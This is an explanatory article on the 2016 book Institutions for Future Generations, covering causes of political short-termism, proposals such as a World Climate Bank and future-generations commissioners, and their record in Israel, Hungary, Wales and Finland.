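# Institutions for Future Generations (2016): the book's proposals for representing future people and their later use

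## The book and its account of why governments favour the present

*Institutions for Future Generations* is a collection of 24 chapters on how governments and other bodies could take better account of people not yet born. Two political philosophers, Iñigo González-Ricoy of the University of Barcelona and Axel Gosseries of the University of Louvain, edited the book, and Oxford University Press published it in December 2016. The contributors, mostly philosophers, political theorists and economists, start from the worry that policy favours the present too much, and most of the book is about remedies.

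The book has four parts. Two introductory chapters set out the problem. Four more address general questions: what generations owe one another, how to measure fairness between them, whether anybody can represent the unborn, and whether one generation may bind the next. The remaining eighteen chapters discuss particular proposals, which the editors divide by purpose. Eight concern future-focused institutions, which González-Ricoy and Gosseries define as bodies whose main or only purpose is to make policy more long-term. The clearest example is an ombudsman for future generations. The other ten concern future-beneficial institutions, which have another main purpose but also benefit later people. One of these is Virginie Pérotin's chapter on firms that their employees own and manage. According to Rutsche's (2017) review of *Institutions for Future Generations*, Pérotin argues that the current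 members of such a firm cannot use up its accumulated capital, so it remains intact for later members.

In the book, Marcel Szabó, then Hungary's commissioner for future generations, proposes a one per cent tax on international trade to pay for conserving natural resources. Claudio López-Guerra proposes that politicians agree to rely on certain public services during and after their time in office. Other contributors write about constitutional clauses, pension funds, party constitutions and alumni on university boards.

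### When favouring the present is wrong

Short-termism means giving present benefits priority over future ones in policy, and it is not always a mistake. If later people will be richer, it may be fair to leave them a larger share of the costs, because a given sum matters less to the rich. A government that could invest its money at a profit also has reason to value a distant benefit less than the same benefit today. González-Ricoy accepts both points in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, a survey he wrote after the book. The objectionable kind of short-termism is narrower, and the political theorist Simon Caney, in his chapter of the book, divides it into two wrongs, waste and the breach of a duty to later people.

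Waste harms even living people when a government picks a policy that costs nothing extra now, or brings a small early gain, but later costs the same citizens far more than they saved. In *Political Institutions for the Future*, Caney gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005. He says citizens paid 15 times more for work after the disaster than preparation would have cost.

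That figure needs correcting. Caney takes it from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, but the page he cites estimates that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage across the United States, not for Katrina alone. The estimate doesn't include relief costs. Caney's point still holds and may be stronger, since a national average is better evidence of a habit than a single storm. Healy and Malhotra also found that more than $7 of the $15 is saved within a single election cycle, so much of the loss from underspending falls on people who are already alive and voting. By their rough calculation, spending one more dollar per person on preparedness in the 2000 cycle would have left the country about $4 billion better off, though they expect the return to fall as spending rises, because the most pressing projects will already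 have been done.

Whether a policy breaches a duty to later people depends on what the living owe them, and theories disagree about this. Suppose the living have a standard of living of 100, a policy will leave their successors at 80, and 60 is enough for a decent life. On a sufficiency view, the living have done nothing wrong, because everyone has enough. An egalitarian objects to the gap. A prioritarian doesn't object to the gap itself, but thinks benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and so gives extra weight to what the successors could gain. If the successors will instead be at 150, strict equality provides a reason to make them worse off even if nobody gains, which many philosophers count against the view. Prioritarianism provides no such reason, though it gives more weight to benefiting the living when a benefit could go to either group.

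Caney's rough standard is broadly equal opportunities for a good life over time, with departures where some people can gain without others losing too much. González-Ricoy counts today's children among future generations, and thinks the living owe them equality but owe the unborn only sufficiency, partly because nobody can work out what would make people centuries away exactly as well off as we are. On his view, wrongful short-termism gets harder to prove as the horizon lengthens, because a policy that leaves distant people much poorer than us, but not deprived, would not be wrongfully short-termist.

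### What drives the bias

In their opening chapter, *Designing institutions for future generations* (2016), the editors sort the causes of short-termism into epistemic, motivational and institutional ones. These correspond roughly to what people know, what they want, and what their institutions reward or permit. Caney lists fourteen causes, including the 24-hour news cycle and procrastination, and most of them fit these categories.

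Some of the causes concern knowledge. Gradual problems are easy to miss. If a lake shrinks a little each year, the change is not news on any given day, and by the time the loss is obvious, the cheap remedies are no longer available. Uncertainty also leads people to favour the present. González-Ricoy cites a finding by the psychologist Shane Frederick that people seem to value future lives less than present ones mainly because they doubt that those people will exist or that the benefit will ever reach them. Once Frederick controlled for this doubt, the preference disappeared. Short-termism is commonly explained by pure time preference, the habit of counting a benefit as worth less only because it comes later, but Frederick's result suggests that some apparent impatience is doubt that the benefit will arrive.

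The standard account of governments' motives is that voters are impatient and politicians want to keep their jobs. Healy and Malhotra tested a version of it with county-level data from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They found that relief spending after a disaster won votes for the president's party, at about $27,000 a vote, but they detected no such effect for preparedness spending. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle.

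Healy and Malhotra found that money spent in the year before an election won about as much support as money spent over three years, which is not what one would expect of impatient voters. They also found that relief won votes only when it reached individuals as direct payments. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out that the earlier study measured election returns, not opinions. Their large national surveys found that most Americans support more spending on prevention, even if it means higher taxes or less relief, and prefer candidates who offer it. Survey answers may not match votes, but they also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass about as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention and that politicians misjudge what voters think of it. If they are right, a leading example of bad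 motives is really an example of missing information, and the remedy is to publicise prevention rather than to shield officials from voters.

Well-informed and well-meaning governments can still favour the present because of the institutions they work in. If auditors review a department every year or every three years, its managers will focus on results that appear within that time. A government also has little reason to pay for the early, most expensive years of a long project if it expects the next government to cancel it.

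The book's second chapter, by Michael MacKenzie, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, sorts the sources of short-termism by actor. They are voters, politicians, special interest groups, and future people themselves, because they are powerless. Spector (2018), reviewing *Institutions for Future Generations*, singles out the incentive to maximise votes and the pressure that interest groups exert. Sorting by actor helps reformers identify whose behaviour has to change. A rule that curbs vote-seeking by politicians may do nothing about an oil company that stands to lose money now. In his doctoral dissertation, *Future Publics* (2013), MacKenzie calls the case against democracy the "democratic myopia thesis" and argues that it is incomplete, because democratic debate also changes what people want and can turn a short-sighted position into a liability.

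Another problem with blaming elections is that every democracy holds them, so they cannot explain why democracies differ greatly in how much debt they run up, how much they spend on education and how well they keep their forests, as González-Ricoy observes. Elections might still make every democracy favour the present to some degree. One would then expect the effect to be strongest just before a vote, and the evidence for that is mixed. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviews the empirical and experimental work. One study found that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years. Another found no effect of election years on carbon dioxide emissions in rich countries, and a third found that members of the US House of Representatives, in both parties, become more likely to vote for environmental bills as an election approaches.

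Countries without competitive elections do not do better either. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, González-Ricoy writes that democracies outdo autocracies on forests, public finances and early childhood education, but insists that they still have a built-in bias towards the short term. The comparison makes it hard to treat elections as the cause of short-termism. Ogami's review points instead to conditions that vary between democracies. Politicians who feel safe in their seats tend to be readier to accept costs now for benefits later, as do parties that share power and so expect to keep some influence over future decisions. These findings favour the less glamorous half of the book. Power-sharing is a future-beneficial arrangement that can be defended without appealing to the interests of future people, and González-Ricoy thinks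 such arrangements may be easier to adopt for that reason.

### Caney's four criteria

Caney proposes four criteria for judging a remedy. The first is effectiveness, meaning whether the proposal reduces harmful short-termism. He wants each proposal compared both with doing nothing and with rival proposals, since reformers have limited money and energy. A proposal that reduces the problem without eliminating it still counts as a success.

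Moral legitimacy covers both results and procedure. A reform might put unreasonable burdens on some living people, or it might give power to people nobody elected.

Political sustainability is a proposal's tendency to stay in operation, which includes keeping its funding. Caney cites Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which began work in 2000 and closed in March 2011, as a warning. He adds that durability is a merit only if a proposal already does well on effectiveness and legitimacy, because nobody should want a bad institution to last.

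Political accessibility is whether a proposed institution could be established from where we are now. It can conflict directly with sustainability. For example, an amendment to the US Constitution is very hard to undo, and for the same reason very hard to pass.

Rutsche complained that most of the book's chapters contain little about feasibility and stability, roughly Caney's last two criteria. Rutsche called this "a minor quarrel", but the complaint is fair and more important than that.

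### A worked case: the World Climate Bank

The philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley made one of the book's most ambitious proposals in *A World Climate Bank* (2016). They claim that the world can control climate change without anyone in any generation making a sacrifice.

Broome and Foley start from standard economics. People who burn coal pay for the coal but not for the harm their emissions do to others. This is normally inefficient, meaning that some change would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement). The victims could pay the polluters to pollute less, and both would gain. Future people seem to have no way of paying, but an example with two islands shows how they could. Smog from Windward Island blows onto Leeward Island, and the wind is so strong that the Leeward Islanders can send nothing back, so no deal is possible. If the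 Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, though, they can cut their smog and keep some of the gifts as payment. The living are in the Windward Islanders' position, because they leave their successors roads, cities and natural resources along with the greenhouse gas.

In an invented example of this exchange, people alive today produce 100 units, and each unit of conventional investment, such as a road or a factory, yields 2 units to later people. A World Climate Bank sells bonds worth 8 units, which savers buy instead of investing 8 units in roads and factories. The bank spends 6 units on wind farms and insulation, and pays 2 to people whom higher energy prices would otherwise leave worse off.

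| Invented units | Without the bank | With the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption by the living | 80 | 82 |
| Conventional investment | 20 | 12 |
| Green investment | 0 | 6 |
| Later yield of conventional investment | 40 | 24 |
| Later climate damage | 30 | 10 |
| Left to later people on balance | 10 | 14 |

The living give up nothing, and later people lose 16 units of yield but escape 20 units of damage. The bonds cause this switch by raising interest rates, which crowds out the private projects with the lowest returns. Resources in effect move backwards in time, but Broome and Foley say this is "not literally borrowing from the future", though politicians may like to call it that. When the bonds fall due, future governments will pay future bondholders. The debt passes between people alive at the same time, and later generations give up the roads and factories that were not built.

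Broome and Foley acknowledge that the scheme leaves an injustice in place. If someone harms you every day and you pay him to stop, you are both better off, but he has still wronged you. They also accept that the best outcome would require the living to consume less, but they settle for second best because years of climate negotiations have convinced them that governments will not agree to a sacrifice.

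The bank would have to last for centuries, because climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years. Broome and Foley contemplate bonds that mature in 300 years, whereas bond markets treat about fifty years as long-term. To make such a promise credible, they want states to commit shares of their tax revenue irreversibly. They recognise that states might leave, so they propose making membership of the bank a condition of belonging to the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. By Caney's criteria, this makes the bank more sustainable but less accessible, because governments that refused modest sacrifices in climate talks would have to commit revenue for centuries.

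The main objection is to the claim that nobody loses. Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher who directs the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, raised it in a response printed with Broome and Foley's 2022 restatement of the proposal, also titled *A World Climate Bank*. The ordinary notion of efficiency compares how the same people fare under two policies. But climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes which people will exist and how many. Arrhenius concludes that the ordinary notion does not apply. The 2022 paper tries to meet the difficulty by requiring only that the resources left to future people be at least as good as before. Whether they are depends on the measure. Suppose that 10 people would have shared the 10 units in the table, and that 20 different people will share the 14. The total has risen, but the share per head has fallen from 1 to 0.7.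 Choosing between the two measures takes a moral argument, which Broome and Foley had hoped to avoid.

The objection is at least as damaging to the 2016 chapter, which relies on the ordinary notion throughout. González-Ricoy answers a related puzzle about rights by arguing that the living can owe duties to future people as a type, whoever they turn out to be. This may preserve the idea that later generations can be wronged, but it doesn't solve the problem for Pareto improvements, which require comparing outcomes for particular people.

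Arrhenius still thinks the bank is easy to defend on pragmatic moral grounds. But he doubts that it needs everyone's consent, because no great reform, including universal suffrage, has ever been in everyone's interest. Reformers won by getting enough powerful people on their side. He also asks why rich governments could not buy out the fossil fuel companies themselves, since they could bring the price down by threatening nationalisation, which a bank cannot do.

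## Ombudsmen, commissioners and trustees for future people

Voters choose their representatives, tell them what they want and can dismiss them. Unborn people can do none of these things, so it is unclear how anybody could represent them rather than merely act for their benefit. A representative's acts count as the acts of the people she represents, which is why Americans can say that they passed a law through Congress. A guardian acts for a child's benefit, but her decisions do not count as the child's.

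*Enfranchising the future* (González-Ricoy and Rey, 2019) distinguishes two main arguments for trying to represent future people. The argument from justice is that the living have duties to later people, and a representative might help ensure that these are fulfilled. If a carbon tax would do that better, this argument gives no reason to appoint a representative. The argument from democratic legitimacy is that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to be included in making it, whether or not this improves the result. Future people cannot instruct a representative. This is a much bigger problem for the argument from legitimacy, because a tax that benefits future people still does not include them in the decision.

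A representative would also have to guess what future people want, and future people will disagree among themselves. People in 2060 may prefer cheap energy that harms people in 2160. Anja Karnein of Binghamton University wrote the book's chapter on representation. In a passage that González-Ricoy quotes, she warns that officials may find speaking for the unborn "a convenient and self-righteous way to avoid their duties to contemporaries".

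Karnein still thinks representation is possible. According to Rutsche, she argues that a modified form of "surrogate representation" comes closest to the ideal. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge developed the idea of surrogate representation for legislators who represent people outside their own districts. A gay legislator elected by one district may represent gay people across a country because he shares something with them or has publicly taken up their cause. González-Ricoy and Rey extend the idea to people living at other times, so that a legislator who campaigns against dangerous warming could represent the people whom warming will harm.

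The comparison is limited because future people can't publicly object when a legislator misrepresents them, as a gay voter in another district can. Suitable surrogates are also hard to find. Karnein and Dominic Roser have argued that even young people may prefer adapting to climate change, which helps them soon, to cutting emissions, which mostly helps people born much later. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, look for representatives whom future people could hypothetically accept. They conclude that communities already suffering from climate change qualify best, because their experience is closest to that of future people and they have a motive to act. This is a sensible answer for climate planning, but it is harder to say who should represent future people on pensions or public debt.

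Commissioners usually have no special resemblance to future people, so for such offices González-Ricoy and Rey use what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls indicative representation. A jury takes no instructions from the public, but its verdict indicates what the public would decide after hearing the same evidence. Similarly, an independent expert with a narrow brief might decide roughly as future people would. But a jury is a good indicator partly because its members come from the public, and a commissioner can't be drawn from future generations. Some theorists would therefore limit the office to things that almost anyone will need, such as food, water and self-government.

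The book's editors give a simpler reply to the lack of consent, which González-Ricoy repeats in his later survey. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the operation serves her interests, and serving future people's interests could replace their consent in the same way. This reply works only if the office does serve those interests, which is harder to check than in the surgeon's case, where doctors broadly agree on what would help the patient and she may wake up and complain.

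### The non-identity problem

Which future people exist depends on what the living decide, whereas a surgeon's patient exists before the surgeon decides anything. Arrhenius made this point about future people against the World Climate Bank. It creates the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government must choose between coal and wind power. After a century or more, the people alive under the coal policy will be different individuals from those who would have lived under the wind policy. If their lives are worth living, coal has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. A commissioner who opposes coal on their behalf is asking for a policy under which they would not exist. Nor can she represent the people who would have lived under the wind policy, because they will never exist if the government chooses coal.

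The problem threatens the idea of representation even more directly than it threatens the bank, yet the book barely addresses it. Karnein mentions it only in a footnote, although a reader would expect her chapter to discuss it.

The best available reply is that the commissioner speaks for whoever will be alive, and compares their condition with a standard instead of with another life they might have had. Someone in 2150 without clean water falls below a decent minimum, even though no other policy would have given clean water to her in particular. The political theorist Dennis Thompson takes a similar approach in *Representing Future Generations* (2010), suggesting that something like the value of future human flourishing needs representing.

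Thompson acknowledges a drawback to this reply. Ordinary political representation assumes identifiable constituents, and an abstract value is not a constituent, so the commissioner protects a standard instead of representing particular people. That is enough for the argument from justice, but it creates a difficulty for the argument from legitimacy, which starts from the claims of the individuals whom a decision affects. The problem does not arise for children who are already alive, and much of real commissioners' work concerns them.

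### An ombudsman who cannot compel anyone

In *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, the book's chapter on the subject, Beckman and Uggla propose an ombudsman who can investigate, advise and publish but cannot punish or compel. If a ministry planned to cut spending on flood defences, the ombudsman could report what the cut would cost later, but the minister could still go ahead.

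Beckman and Uggla see this weakness as an advantage. Parliaments and governments are more likely to accept an official who cannot overrule them, which makes the proposal more accessible in Caney's sense. It also fits better with most views of democratic legitimacy, because elected politicians still make the decisions. Beckman and Uggla argue from the record of ombudsmen in other fields that such officials can still sometimes make a political difference.

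González-Ricoy objects that legitimacy is about more than coercion. An advisory body can also lack legitimacy, for instance if it exceeds its mandate or misuses public money. He is right, but this is a reason to audit the ombudsman and define her job carefully rather than to do without one.

A more serious limit is that an ombudsman addresses only some of the causes of short-termism. Rutsche finds the chapter generally convincing, but considers it obvious that the office must be part of a bigger "package" of reforms. An ombudsman can publicize information that voters lack, which could do a lot of good if Gilens and colleagues are right that voters would reward disaster prevention if they heard about it. She can do much less about an industry that stands to lose money now, or about a government that expects its successor to cancel a project.

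She may not win much public trust either. González-Ricoy cites survey experiments by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews in which giving authority to independent bodies had no observable effect on support for long-term investments, while binding rules increased it. Jacobs and Matthews think citizens usually don't know what motivates the officials in such bodies.

### Thompson's trustees

Thompson would give trustees the narrower task of protecting the democratic process, so that future citizens can decide for themselves what they need. The modest version of this duty requires the living to leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have themselves. It borrows from John Locke's rule that someone who takes land must leave "enough and as good" for others. The demanding version requires the living to increase their successors' control as far as they can without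 reducing their own.

The proposal is attractive because the trustees need to know little about future people. They assume only that there will be citizens who should have a say in the laws that bind them, and don't have to predict which individuals will be alive or whether people in 2200 will want national parks. Thompson models the trustees on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the common people. Modern trustees might be an independent commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens. Governments would have to justify any harm that a policy might do to future citizens' democratic capacities, either to the trustees or to another independent authority.

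Thompson's trustees and Beckman and Uggla's ombudsman would disagree about some cases. Suppose a policy leaves people in 2100 much poorer, but with fair elections and a free press. The ombudsman would object, but the trustees would have grounds to object only if the poverty weakened democracy. Thompson can answer that competent self-government depends on robust social institutions, which a ruined economy may not be able to support. But the more he relies on that answer, the more the trustees must make the predictions about future welfare that his proposal was meant to avoid.

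### Israel, Hungary and Wales

*Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (Smith, 2019) compares the offices that three governments have tried. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from any government body and examine any bill outside defence and foreign affairs. He could also ask a parliamentary committee for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice allowed him to delay legislation. Shoham rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes, because he expected it to antagonise all sides.

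Shoham's term ended in 2006 and the Knesset did not replace him. According to a later review by the Knesset's research centre, members complained about the cost and felt that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Some religious politicians suspected him of a secular bias. The philosophical question of who can speak for the unborn also became a practical problem for the office, because people asked Shoham more than once where he got the authority to do so.

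Hungary's parliamentary commissioner for future generations began work in 2008. Sándor Fülöp, the only person to hold the post in its original form, investigated citizens' complaints, mainly about the environment, and could take laws to the Constitutional Court. He could also suspend administrative actions that he thought breached the constitutional duty to protect the environment. He never used this power, because his staff was small and he thought using it would turn an overseer into part of the government.

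The right-wing Fidesz government adopted a new constitution in 2011 that removed many checks on its power. From 2012 the commissioner was a deputy to the general ombudsman, had a tiny staff, and could not investigate or publish an opinion without the ombudsman's agreement. Smith adds that Fülöp had clashed with wealthy supporters of the government. Marcel Szabó, who proposed the trade tax in the book, held this weaker post when the book came out.

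In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner, who took office in 2016. The commissioner oversees the Welsh Government and other public bodies but has no power over legislation. The Act now covers 55 public bodies, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). These bodies must set objectives that serve seven well-being goals and must consider the long term. The commissioner advises them, monitors their progress, makes recommendations and can conduct a formal review under section 20 of the Act. The latest review, Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026), is called Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy.

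The annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in the Wales of 2050, who thanks people today for clean air and for making difficult decisions. The message is effective, but it also illustrates the problem of authorisation, because the commissioner's office wrote it on behalf of the future people the office represents.

Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres in Wales* that in November 2026 the current commissioner, Derek Walker, asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until there are national guidance and safeguards. He also wants decisions to follow the 2015 Act. The countryside charity CPRW then backed a pause until the centres' collective environmental impact can be assessed, according to Shipton (2026) in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in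 Wales*. Collective impact is an example of a gradual problem, because a council that considers one application at a time may approve each of them without ever considering the total.

Friends of the Earth had already given other reasons for a pause in its petition *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*. It objects that the centres can use huge amounts of electricity and water, that some councils have approved them without fully considering the effects, and that Wales has no plan for them. But in September the Labour politician Andy Burnham said that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" and that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

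Walker can only ask for a pause, whereas Fülöp could have suspended an approval he thought unconstitutional. The campaigners' reasons also mostly concern people already alive. That avoids the non-identity problem, but an environmental agency could give the same reasons without mentioning future generations.

### Do strong powers shorten an office's life?

The three cases suggest that a commissioner who can obstruct a government is more likely to lose the office than one who gives advice. The Israeli and Hungarian commissioners could obstruct the government, and both lost their offices within about five years. The Welsh commissioner gives advice, and the office still exists after ten. Israel provides the clearest support, because members of the Knesset gave the commissioner's excessive authority as a reason for ending the office. But three cases are very few, and the offices differed in other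 ways. Fidesz was removing checks and balances generally, so a weaker Hungarian commissioner might have lost the office too. Wales had made sustainable development a founding principle of its devolved government in 1999, which probably helped its commissioner to last.

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies that bring future people's interests into policymaking. He found 25, of which 16 still existed. His broad definition includes many councils for sustainable development.

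| Type of body | Found | Still existing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent guardians, such as the three commissioners | 9 | 4 |
| Advisory or coordinating bodies inside government or parliament | 6 | 4 |
| Councils of businesses, unions, charities and other groups | 10 | 8 |

Rose also scored each body's formal capacity to influence decisions by adding up its powers, its access to government and its legal basis. The two highest-scoring bodies, the original Hungarian and Israeli offices, no longer exist, and neither do the four lowest-scoring ones. Rose suggests that politicians may see a strong guardian as a rival and a very weak one as superfluous. But this pattern rests on a handful of cases with different histories. One of the weak bodies, for example, was an earlier Welsh commissioner who was only a stopgap.

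The use of strong powers probably didn't cause the trouble either, since Shoham rarely used his and Fülöp never used the most drastic of his. Shoham recalled that criticism grew as more people heard the commission's views. If prominence provokes politicians, an advisory commissioner who takes on a popular project or a rich industry may also be in danger.

Constitutional protection does not guarantee an office's survival, since Hungary's was the only one of the three that had it and the governing party wrote a new constitution. Smith would instead involve the public systematically in the commissioner's work, so that living people have a reason to defend the office. Eight of the ten councils in Rose's table have survived, which fits this advice because their members come from organised groups that can protest. Tremmel (2021), in *Four Branches Model of Government*, would change the offices'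 powers, letting them propose laws but not delay or block them. Parliament would keep the final decision, but it could also vote down every proposal.

### Evidence of effects on policy

An office can last for decades without having any effect, and Rose's scores measure only these bodies' formal powers. He calls for research on their real impact. Much of the available evidence comes from the commissioners' own accounts of their work. Shoham reports that he reviewed and initiated dozens of bills, on subjects from preventive healthcare to the Israeli coast. Walker writes in his annual report that the past year showed that "this legislation works". These accounts don't show what would have happened without the commissioners. A better test would compare decisions by Welsh public bodies with similar decisions in England, where the Act does not apply, before and after 2016. Until such results exist,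 the case for a commissioner's effectiveness rests mainly on Beckman and Uggla's analogy with other ombudsmen.

### The United Nations and the European Union

Campaigners have also sought posts above the national level. At the United Nations' Rio+20 conference in 2012, governments narrowly rejected a high commissioner for future generations, according to González-Ricoy and Rey. Farsight's *How the UN Plans to Govern for Generations to Come* describes how the question of representing future people returned at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Governments there adopted a Declaration on Future Generations but only took note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy.

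A 2010 proposal would have given the European Union an independent guardian who could bring cases before the European Court of Justice. In December 2024 the European Commission instead gave responsibility for intergenerational fairness to one of its own members, Glenn Micallef. He is part of the executive that an independent guardian would oversee, and he is also responsible for youth, culture and sport.

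## Changing how parliaments decide

An ombudsman or commissioner advises a parliament without much changing how it decides. Several contributors to the book would change what a parliament must discuss, who sits in it, how easily a minority can slow it down, or which laws it may pass. Caney's proposal is among the mildest because it gives nobody a new power to make or block laws.

### A five-part package

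Caney starts from Finland, where the government must publish a Report on the Future on a subject the prime minister chooses. A parliamentary Committee for the Future helps the opposition respond and studies long-term trends. The first three parts of Caney's package strengthen this arrangement, and the last two supply the information it needs.

| Part | What Caney changes or adds | Causes of short-termism it should counter |
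|---|---|---|
| Manifesto for the Future | Every new government must respond to the trends that an independent council identifies, instead of choosing its own topic | Procrastination, weakness of will, overconfidence, self-interest and neglect of distant problems |
| Committee for the Future | It examines all policies and can summon ministers and civil servants | The same five |
| "Visions for the Future" day | Government and opposition regularly defend their long-term policies in public | The same five |
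| Council for the Future | Experts chosen by professional associations report on trends and on the likely effects of current and alternative policies | Ignorance of the future, and problems that grow gradually |
| Performance indicators | Departments track long-term goals, and reviews cover long periods instead of one or three years | Short audit periods and short-term targets |

The package relies heavily on psychology. People who put things off are more likely to act once they have decided when, where and how, so the manifesto requires ministers to write a plan. Caney also wants to use politicians' self-interest. They dislike looking unprepared, so public questioning gives them a reason to prepare.

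Pensions are a good test because politicians often postpone reforming them. Suppose a country pays each pensioner 20,000 a year out of workers' contributions. It has four workers for each pensioner today, so each worker pays 5,000. By 2060 it will have only two, and each will pay 10,000 unless something changes. The council publishes this forecast and compares the effects of raising the pension age, cutting pensions and doing nothing. The new government must respond in its manifesto, where it promises to raise the pension age from 65 to 68 by two months a year. The committee examines the bill and asks the finance minister why the change will take eighteen years. On the Visions for the Future day, the opposition criticises the plan but must also defend its own. The pensions ministry then reports the expected contribution per worker in 2060 as well as this year's spending, and auditors judge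 the reform over decades.

Three years later, with an election approaching, the government proposes to freeze the pension age at 65 and a half. The committee can question the minister and the council can calculate what the freeze will cost future workers, but the freeze still becomes law if a majority votes for it. The package is therefore more useful when a government has overlooked the future than when it understands the cost but cares more about winning the election.

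Caney's chart of causes and remedies has the same gap, covering nine of his fourteen causes. The five it leaves out include politicians' dependence on voters at the next election and on firms with short time horizons. These are close to the two pressures Spector singled out in his review. Public debate may weaken them indirectly, since voters might punish a minister who defends the freeze badly, but nothing in the package removes them.

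Caney argues at length that the package would be effective, but on political accessibility, one of his own criteria, he writes only that it is "clearly politically accessible". Rutsche's complaint about feasibility exempts some chapters, but it applies to this one. Finland provides some of the missing evidence, because its parliament has accepted a committee and a regular government report. It offers less support for Caney's largest addition, which is to send all policies through the committee. The political scientist Voitto Helander (1991), in *Reunahuomautuksia*, counted 4,753 bills that Finland's parliament passed between 1966 and 1986, or about 226 a year. At that rate, the committee would have to examine more than four bills every week, as well as policies that need no legislation. It would need a large staff or would have to let most bills through with little scrutiny.

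### The record of Finland's committee

The Finnish committee has 17 members and works mostly on projects it chooses itself. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, this freedom is one of the main sources of the committee's strength. The committee also advises other committees, but does not examine every bill. A committee on Caney's model would therefore give up much of that freedom in exchange for more regular influence over legislation.

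The best recent evidence comes from Hanretty and Koskimaa's *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (2025), which used speeches in parliament to measure how much individual legislators focused on the future before, during and after their time on the committee. Membership had a statistically significant effect. The study followed the same people over time, which largely rules out the possibility that the committee simply attracts politicians who already care about the future. But members may talk about the future more because committee business requires it, and a change in speeches need not lead to a change in laws.

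Oras Tynkkynen, a former vice chair whom Caney consulted, thinks the committee has taught a generation of politicians, including a prime minister who once chaired it, to think about the future. But in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, he considers its impact the biggest open question. He adds that money is tight, that some legislators regard the committee as second tier, and that most Finns don't know what it does. The last point matters for Caney's package because a committee that cannot block a bill depends on other people paying attention.

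### Letting a third of parliament delay a bill

In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli (2016) proposes that one third of legislators should be able to delay a bill or demand a referendum on it if they believe it could seriously harm future people. In a parliament of 150 seats, any 50 members could do this. They would first have to present a plausible case, and members who disagreed would then have to rebut it. A smaller group, perhaps 15 members, could take the dispute to a constitutional court, which could refuse the request.

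Under Ekeli's proposal, the delay lasts until voters have elected a new parliament, so its length varies. With elections every four years, a bill passed two months after an election could be delayed almost four years, while one passed two months before an election would be delayed only two months. The timing of a referendum is more predictable, because it would take place at least a year after the minority demanded it, and Ekeli suggests an upper limit of two years. In both cases an ordinary majority makes the final decision.

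Ekeli's best argument is that the rule could work even when nobody uses it, because a government that wants to avoid a long delay has a reason to consult the minority before it introduces a bill. The minority also answers to ordinary voters, which is an improvement on the political theorist Andrew Dobson's plan to reserve seats for representatives whom only environmentalists could elect. Ekeli objects that Dobson's plan would give environmentalists two votes each, and that they are not the only people who care about the future.

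An opposition could use the rule against any bill it dislikes. Ekeli replies that the court can reject such requests and that voters can punish the members who make them. Finland had a very similar rule from 1906 to 1992, although Ekeli treats his as a new experiment. In Finland, 67 of the 200 members could defer most kinds of bill, and before 1987 the deferral lasted until after the next election.

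Helander found that the rule was mainly a weapon for the opposition. Between 1917 and 1986, members forced votes on deferring 397 bills and deferred 102, of which parliament later passed only 20. Many of the others lapsed because new bills had replaced them, often with concessions to the minority. The threat of deferral mattered more than its use, because governments bargained with the opposition in advance. Mattila (1997), in *From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority*, adds that when these talks failed, the government usually withheld or withdrew the bill.

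This history supports Ekeli's claim that a power to delay makes majorities negotiate. Scholars whom Mattila cites see the rule as a major source of Finland's consensus politics in the 1970s and 1980s, which fits Ogami's findings on power-sharing. But the bargaining need not favour the future. In the early 1990s, left-wing parties used the rule to block all attempts to cut welfare spending, and in 1992 parliament abolished the rule except to protect basic social assistance. The cuts may have been unwise, but advocates of long-term budgeting often want governments to make immediate sacrifices of this kind.

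Finland's rule didn't require the minority to show that a bill would harm future people, so Ekeli's version might have prevented some of these delays. It would not have prevented all of them, because the parties could have argued sincerely that cuts would harm children. Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, recognises that both sides of a dispute may appeal to the interests of future people. For example, a majority might support nuclear power because it limits warming, while a minority opposes it because of its risks. He thinks this is harmless because the rule only prolongs the debate, but if the majority is right, the delay harms future people.

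The rule also works only against new bills. In the pension example, 50 members could delay the freeze, but another 50 could have delayed the original increase. Members could not use the rule if parliament ignored pensions and no bill was introduced.

### Reserving seats for the young

Juliana Bidadanure's chapter defends youth quotas, which would guarantee younger people a minimum share of seats in parliament. A 2026 report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, also presents arguments for youth quotas and for a voting age of 16.

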